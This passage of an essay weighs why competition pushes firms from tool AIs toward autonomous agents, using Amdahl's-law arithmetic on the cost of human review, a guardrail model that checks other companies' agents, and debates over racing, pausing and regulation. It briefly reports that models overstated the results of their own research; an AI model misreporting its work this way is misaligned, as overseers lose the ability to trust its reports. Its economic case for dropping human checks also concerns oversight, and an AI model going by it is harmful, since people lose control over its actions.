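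Elsewhere, though, Aguirre lists intelligent, general and passive oracles among the tools he wants people to build. He admits it may be hard to make a very capable general system that nobody can easily turn into an agent. He suggests, among other things, an oracle that avoids questions about what to do. Such an oracle would be much less useful, because a doctor who asks which of two treatments is more likely to save a patient is asking the same kind of question as the one in the fourth line of the loop.

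## Competitive pressure to build agents

A doctor whose oracle refuses to compare treatments will probably switch to one that answers, and later to a system that also books the operation. Karnofsky's example of a safe tool was Google Maps, but people mostly use it to get somewhere, and would be happy to have a system drive them. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, makes this point in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (Gwern, 2016), arguing that agents have two advantages over tools. They act without waiting for people, and they learn better because they choose their own data and computation.

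AI companies have the commercial motive that Gwern described. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, says they try to make their systems more agentic because users want it. A firm may be drawn to agents even without a competitor. *Tools want to become agents*, an online post, points out that the owner of a very capable tool already has an unusually effective resource in the tool itself. If a haulage firm asks its planning software for the cheapest way to deliver parcels, the best plan may be to let the software dispatch the vans. The firm can tell the software to leave out such plans, but must then accept a more expensive one.

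### How much time a person takes

Suppose a job would take people W hours by hand. A share h of the work still needs a person, and AI does the rest s times faster. The job then takes

hW + (1 − h)W/s

hours. However fast the AI becomes, the first term stays the same, so the job can never go more than 1/h times faster than before. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, and it also set the limit on Licklider's partnership. Gwern applies it to high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a person accounts for half the time each decision takes, better software can at most double the speed. Trading firms therefore keep people out of the loop, and when something goes wrong the losses can mount before anyone understands the problem. Faulty software cost the firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes in 2012.

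Take a job of 100 hours in which a person has to do a tenth of the work and the AI is 50 times faster at the rest. It takes 10 + 90/50 = 11.8 hours. An agent that did the person's share at the same speed would finish in 100/50 = 2 hours. The gap depends on how fast the AI is:

| Speed of the AI (s) | Hours with the person | Hours without | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55 | 50 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 19 | 10 | 1.9 |
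| 50 | 11.8 | 2 | 5.9 |
| 500 | 10.2 | 0.2 | 50.9 |

The ratio equals hs + 1 − h, so it grows roughly in proportion to the AI's speed. A person who barely slows the work when the AI is twice as fast as people causes almost all of the delay when it is 500 times as fast.

The change is less dramatic when measured in hours. Removing the person saves nine hours when s is 10 and just under ten when s is 500. That may not matter to a firm that needs one report by Friday, but it will if each job has to wait for the one before. When s is 500, a rival working without the person can finish 50 jobs in the time the firm takes to finish one.

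Hiring more people helps if they can divide the checking. Ten reviewers working in parallel would cut the 11.8 hours to 2.8, but would cost ten salaries. Enough reviewers can also be hard to find. Gwern reports that the US Air Force found it extremely difficult to hire and keep enough people to oversee its drones, and that the workload seemed to be leading those it had to approve decisions without properly checking them. The Pentagon had promised always to keep a human in the decision, but by 2019 its papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people would only audit afterwards.

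### When checking is worth the wait

People catch mistakes, which may justify the delay. But if a failed attempt does no harm and the firm notices it at once, the agent can try again. An agent that needs two hours per attempt and fails with probability p takes 2/(1 − p) hours on average. Even if it fails four times out of five, it finishes in ten hours on average, sooner than the supervised version. Software with good tests comes close to meeting these conditions, which helps explain why one engineer could leave so much of the Bun rewrite to copies of Claude.

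Where failures are expensive, the comparison changes. The person in the example adds 9.8 hours. Say each of those hours costs the firm $200 in wages and delay, or $1,960 for the job. If the agent makes a serious mistake in 4% of jobs and the person catches half of them, the checking prevents a mistake in 2% of jobs. It pays for itself if a mistake costs more than

$1,960 ÷ 0.02 = $98,000

so a firm that designs bridges would keep the person and one that designs brochures wouldn't. If a better model then cuts the rate of serious mistakes to 0.1%, the figure rises to $3.9 million.

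The firm counts only the losses it has to bear. Even at the 4% error rate, if nine-tenths of the damage falls on strangers, the firm will stop paying a person to check the work unless a mistake does nearly a million dollars of harm in total. Competition can therefore remove people from work where their checking is worth far more than it costs. Buterin's liability rules are meant to make firms bear the losses that now fall on others.

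Gwern doubts that a person in the loop always prevents more mistakes than they cause. He notes that human error now causes the overwhelming majority of airline accidents, and thinks it unclear whether a human pilot makes a flight safer on balance. The accident figures can't settle that, because they leave out the crashes that pilots prevented. His argument about skills is stronger. A driver who always follows the satnav gets worse at noticing when it is wrong, so keeping a person in the loop may become less valuable over time as their skills decline.

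### Whether agents also learn better

Gwern thinks his argument about learning is the more important one. An agent can always behave like a tool by choosing not to act, so with enough experience it should never do worse than a tool, and it will do better wherever acting helps.

Choosing one's own data can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a laboratory wants to find, to the nearest degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 at which a new plastic breaks down. It needs about a thousand tests if it must fix them all in advance, but only ten if it can start at 500 and use each result to halve the remaining range. Most real gains are smaller. Gwern cites adaptive experiments that improve on naive designs by 50% or more, and medical trials that stop early once the evidence is clear. He finds the same advantage inside neural networks, where attention mechanisms control which parts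 of an input get more computation. Other programs choose the training examples, the size of each learning step or the design of the network.

This sense of "agent" is very broad, though. A ten-line program can halve a temperature range without raising any concern that it will resist being switched off. A translation service uses attention throughout but stops when the translation is finished. Bengio's design lets trained components choose tools if their only objective is better predictions, and it lets audited code choose experiments. Drexler's services can search for better network designs. Both designs can therefore have most of the advantages on Gwern's list without including anything that pursues a goal in the world.

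Agents' advantage becomes harder to copy as their choices affect more of their surroundings. Gwern sees layers rather than a sharp line between a program and its surroundings, and argues that a system can achieve more as it models and controls more of these layers. A forecaster, for instance, could improve its record by making the world easier to forecast. Even route-finding apps affect what they predict, since thousands of drivers follow their directions and move the traffic jam somewhere else. Consequence-invariance prevents a Predictor from benefiting from this kind of feedback. If its advice turns out badly, it can't learn from the result until developers add it to the data and retrain the system, while an agent may adjust the same day.

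This probably matters more for some tasks than others. Gwern calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch" but the least bad way to learn to control something complex. Language models fit this account fairly well, since they gain most of their knowledge by imitating text, before any reinforcement learning. A Predictor might therefore match agents in knowledge but still be worse at running a warehouse.

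### Services and their limits

Drexler replies that bounded services give up little capability, so nobody has much to gain by abandoning them. Gwern's remark about wanting to arrive is a weaker objection to this proposal than to Karnofsky's, because Drexler lets services act. His self-driving car, for example, takes its passenger to the destination. He would also keep people out of most of the work and ask them to choose among finished plans.

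If that reduces the share of the work that needs a person from 10% to 1%, the 100-hour job takes 1 + 99/50 ≈ 3 hours, against two for the agent. Few customers would give up a say in the plan to save an hour. But if the AI is 500 times faster than people instead of 50, the services take 1.2 hours and the agent takes 12 minutes. Drexler's claim is a good one for now, but it gets weaker as the AI improves, unless people accept an ever smaller part in the decisions.

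The calculation also assumes that dividing a job among services has no drawbacks, which Ngo disputed. And some customers want something that no bounded service offers. A shop owner may want software that raises her profits for as long as she owns the shop, rather than a pricing plan one week and a supplier list the next. Services can get close to this if she lengthens the deadlines, raises the budgets and stops reading the plans, and competitors give her a reason to do each of these a little at a time. So I expect competition to weaken the limits on services while people continue to call them services.

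### A guardrail for other companies' agents

LawZero doesn't expect its rivals to stop building agents. It wants to attach its guardrail to their models, use the Predictor to speed up scientific research, and eventually offer a basis for safer agents.

Unlike a human reviewer, the guardrail speeds up as computers do, which is a great advantage. If checking each action takes as long as choosing it, the two-hour job takes four hours, and the guardrail still only doubles the time however fast it and the agent both become. False alarms could undo this advantage. If the job involves 1,000 actions, the guardrail wrongly blocks one in 500, and a person needs half an hour to resolve each false alarm, the job takes five hours. At 500 times human speed, it takes 1.4 hours instead of the 12 minutes it would take without the guardrail, and people again account for most of the delay.

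Cost is a bigger obstacle. A guardrail has to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so LawZero would have to keep up with the largest AI companies on a small fraction of their budgets. Otherwise it would have to adapt an existing model and lose the protection of the safety theorem. The companies would also have to want a guardrail, which they might if courts made them pay for the harm their agents do, or if customers refused to buy agents without one.

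The plan to speed up research looks more competitive, because much of science is slow for reasons unrelated to how fast people read. If a drug trial takes 1,000 days, two days spent considering the Predictor's advice add only 0.2%, so an agent that skipped them would gain almost nothing. In work done entirely on computers, those two days could be nearly all of the delay. AI research is largely done on computers, so the pressure to remove people is strongest in the field where many safety researchers most want to keep them.

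Honesty gives safer agents some commercial value. Epoch AI found that models overstated the results of their own research, and a company that relies on such reports wastes money. It might pay more for an agent built around a Predictor that gives accurate odds of success. But the company would have to tell honest reports from false ones, and a confident false report can look better than an honest one that gives a 40% chance of failure.

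### Spreading the means of defence

Gwern's argument counts most against the mech suit, which gives the person more of the work than the other two designs do. Buterin promises only that human steering will produce better results for a while. For the longer run, he relies on spreading defensive capacity so that whoever gets ahead can't dominate everyone else.

Buterin applied this to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others released in April 2025. Buterin describes it as one in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027 and the world reaches either utopia or annihilation by 2030, in an essay that Kokotajlo (2025) reposted as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He objected that the scenario lets the leading AI become immensely powerful while everybody else's defences hardly improve. He argued that if the best AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030,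 the second best should at least be able to fit buildings with air filters and sensors against engineered diseases.

This is a fair criticism of any story in which only the villain gets better technology. Whether it is enough depends partly on how far the second-best AI lags behind the best. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), put the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models that the public can use. If ability, on some scale, doubled every three months, the leader would be twice as capable. If it doubled every two weeks, the leader would be about 90 times as capable (2^6.5). A three-month lag would therefore matter much more in a fast takeover than it does now. Buterin himself told 80,000 Hours that a small lead could grow in this way.

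Amdahl's law applies to defenders too. If installing a ventilation system is 40% of the work and still needs electricians, an AI that designs the system instantly makes the whole job at most two and a half times faster. Software defences are less limited in this way, although people still have to do some tasks by hand, such as restarting a hospital's computers.

Open-weight models also help attackers. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* says the industry expects these models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year. Defenders would get the same capabilities and could use them to find and repair flaws first. This works well for a company with a security team but poorly for a small clinic that hasn't heard about the patch. Buterin's plan therefore depends on people installing defences as quickly as others download models, and he has given more attention to inventing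 the defences than to funding their installation.

### Plan C

Alexander proposes a different response to rivals who won't stop. In late 2026 he wrote *Against SURA*, which argues against the advice to "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition. Under SURA, a company that takes AI safety seriously must stop building frontier models even if it expects others to continue. Its employees, including those who work on safety, should resign, and a country that shares their concern should restrict AI on its own.

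Alexander prefers a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A. He doubts it will happen, so he also wants to preserve Plan C. Under Plan C, as Buterin summarizes it, the safety-minded companies race to widen their lead over the others. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it just before the less careful companies catch up.

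Buterin bases his objection on Alexander's earlier essays, which he greatly admires. In them, Alexander recommends acting in ways that would improve the world if everyone acted like that, and prefers methods that work better for people who are right. Logical argument is such a method, at least in good conditions, while violence works equally well for anyone. Buterin groups racing with violence, since every company can believe it is the good one. He thinks Plan C has a much kinder tone than openly nationalist calls to beat the competition but amounts to basically the same thing.

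He also doubts the plan's premises. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) lists several, including that the winner can align a powerful system and stay in control of it during a high-pressure race. If several companies follow the plan, each may see the others' faster progress or weaker safeguards as a threat, and they end up in an arms race they all entered for the sake of safety. Even if the winner succeeded, most of humanity would depend on it. EconoTimes reports his complaint that plans to share the wealth could mainly benefit citizens of the company's own country, and that no one else would have a legally binding claim.

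In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander says he never preferred racing to a bargain. His first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He objects only to the idea that the better side should surrender when bargaining fails. He wouldn't ask Ukraine to stop fighting on the grounds that war is evil, or ask one country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

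Pace answers with analogies of his own. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government, if it stopped the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them too. The two sets of analogies differ in what happens if the better side wins, because a Ukrainian victory is good for Ukraine, while a doomsday machine may kill everyone no matter who builds it.

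Some invented figures show how much depends on this. Say the chance of disaster is 60% if a reckless company builds superintelligence first and 30% if a careful one does. If the careful company races and wins half the time, the overall risk is 45%. If it quits, the risk is 60%, unless its protest helps to bring about a global pause, which would cut the risk to 10%. Quitting is then the better choice only if it raises the chance of a pause by more than

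(60 − 45) ÷ (60 − 10) = 30 percentage points

which is a great deal to expect from one company. But if the careful company would itself cause a disaster half the time, racing leaves a 55% risk, and ten points are enough. People who think alignment is nearly hopeless and people who think it is merely difficult can therefore agree about everything else and still give that company opposite advice.

The figures don't account for an extra competitor speeding up the race, which Mowshowitz counts heavily against Plan C. He accepts that a global pause may well fail and calls this Alexander's best point. He still expects moderate versions of SURA to help on balance, even if the world ends up with Plan C, because people who resign from major companies while raising the alarm get attention.

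Companies also have options between racing and giving up. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) suggests that a leading company stop its work on new capabilities, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody follows. The company would lose some of its lead without losing the race. Irving concedes that a conditional pause isn't always easier to arrange than a plain one, since the company has to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing. Buterin instead proposes dividing a model's weights among several jurisdictions, which would make it harder for any one organisation to control the whole model. A company that agreed to this would give up part of the advantage it is supposed to protect under Plan C.

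### What one company gains by waiting

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had unilaterally delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, estimated in December that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or eight to twelve hours for each week of delay.

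The figure comes from the group's model of the race. It is so low partly because a rival can reach a dangerous capability first while the leading company waits. If the leader would get there on day 300 and its nearest rival on day 310, a six-week delay by the leader postpones the first arrival by only ten days, and the same delay by the rival doesn't postpone it at all. The figure is also low because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the delay. If every company had paused all its research, the first arrival would have been postponed by the full six weeks.

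Two or three days is a small gain if Anthropic wanted only time. It may gain more from the six weeks of security work, since a thief who fails to steal its model can't use it to race. Restraint may also persuade others. *An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026) reports that when Amodei's first essay on the subject committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators inside the company, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours. By the end of November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence gets, with safeguards before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). However, agreeing to limits is easier than waiting, and a promise to stop at some future level is easiest to make before anyone has reached it.

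### Rules for every competitor

Amodei wants laws so that a careful company doesn't have to rely on such promises. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* (2026) describes the November essay as a five-part vision for legislation: mandatory risk assessments, testing by outsiders, evaluators inside the companies, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

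The wait deliberately adds a fixed term like the one in Amdahl's law. However fast AI becomes at designing its successors, a company that has to wait 90 days for each generation can produce at most about four a year, or six if the wait is 60 days. Its competitors face the same limit, so it doesn't fall behind them by using the time for checks.

The obvious difficulty is that foreign companies might not wait. If only American companies did, a Chinese developer three months behind could catch up during a single 90-day wait. It might not catch up if some of its progress comes from copying American models, because the wait would then slow it too. Raschka's three-month figure also compares only publicly available models, so it doesn't measure the gap between models that companies haven't released.

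Gold asks Amodei to support a different law, one requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. He thinks this would do more to slow AI development. It might, since a company has less reason to spend billions on a model that its rivals can download the same day. But the law would also give every attacker the newest public model, and companies could avoid it by using their best agents only internally.

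None of Amodei's five measures requires a person to approve an agent's actions. A country could add that requirement for dangerous work, much as aviation authorities require pilots. Domestic firms could then no longer win customers by working without human approval, but foreign firms still could. A foreign firm using an AI 50 times faster than people would finish nearly six jobs in the time a supervised firm finished one.
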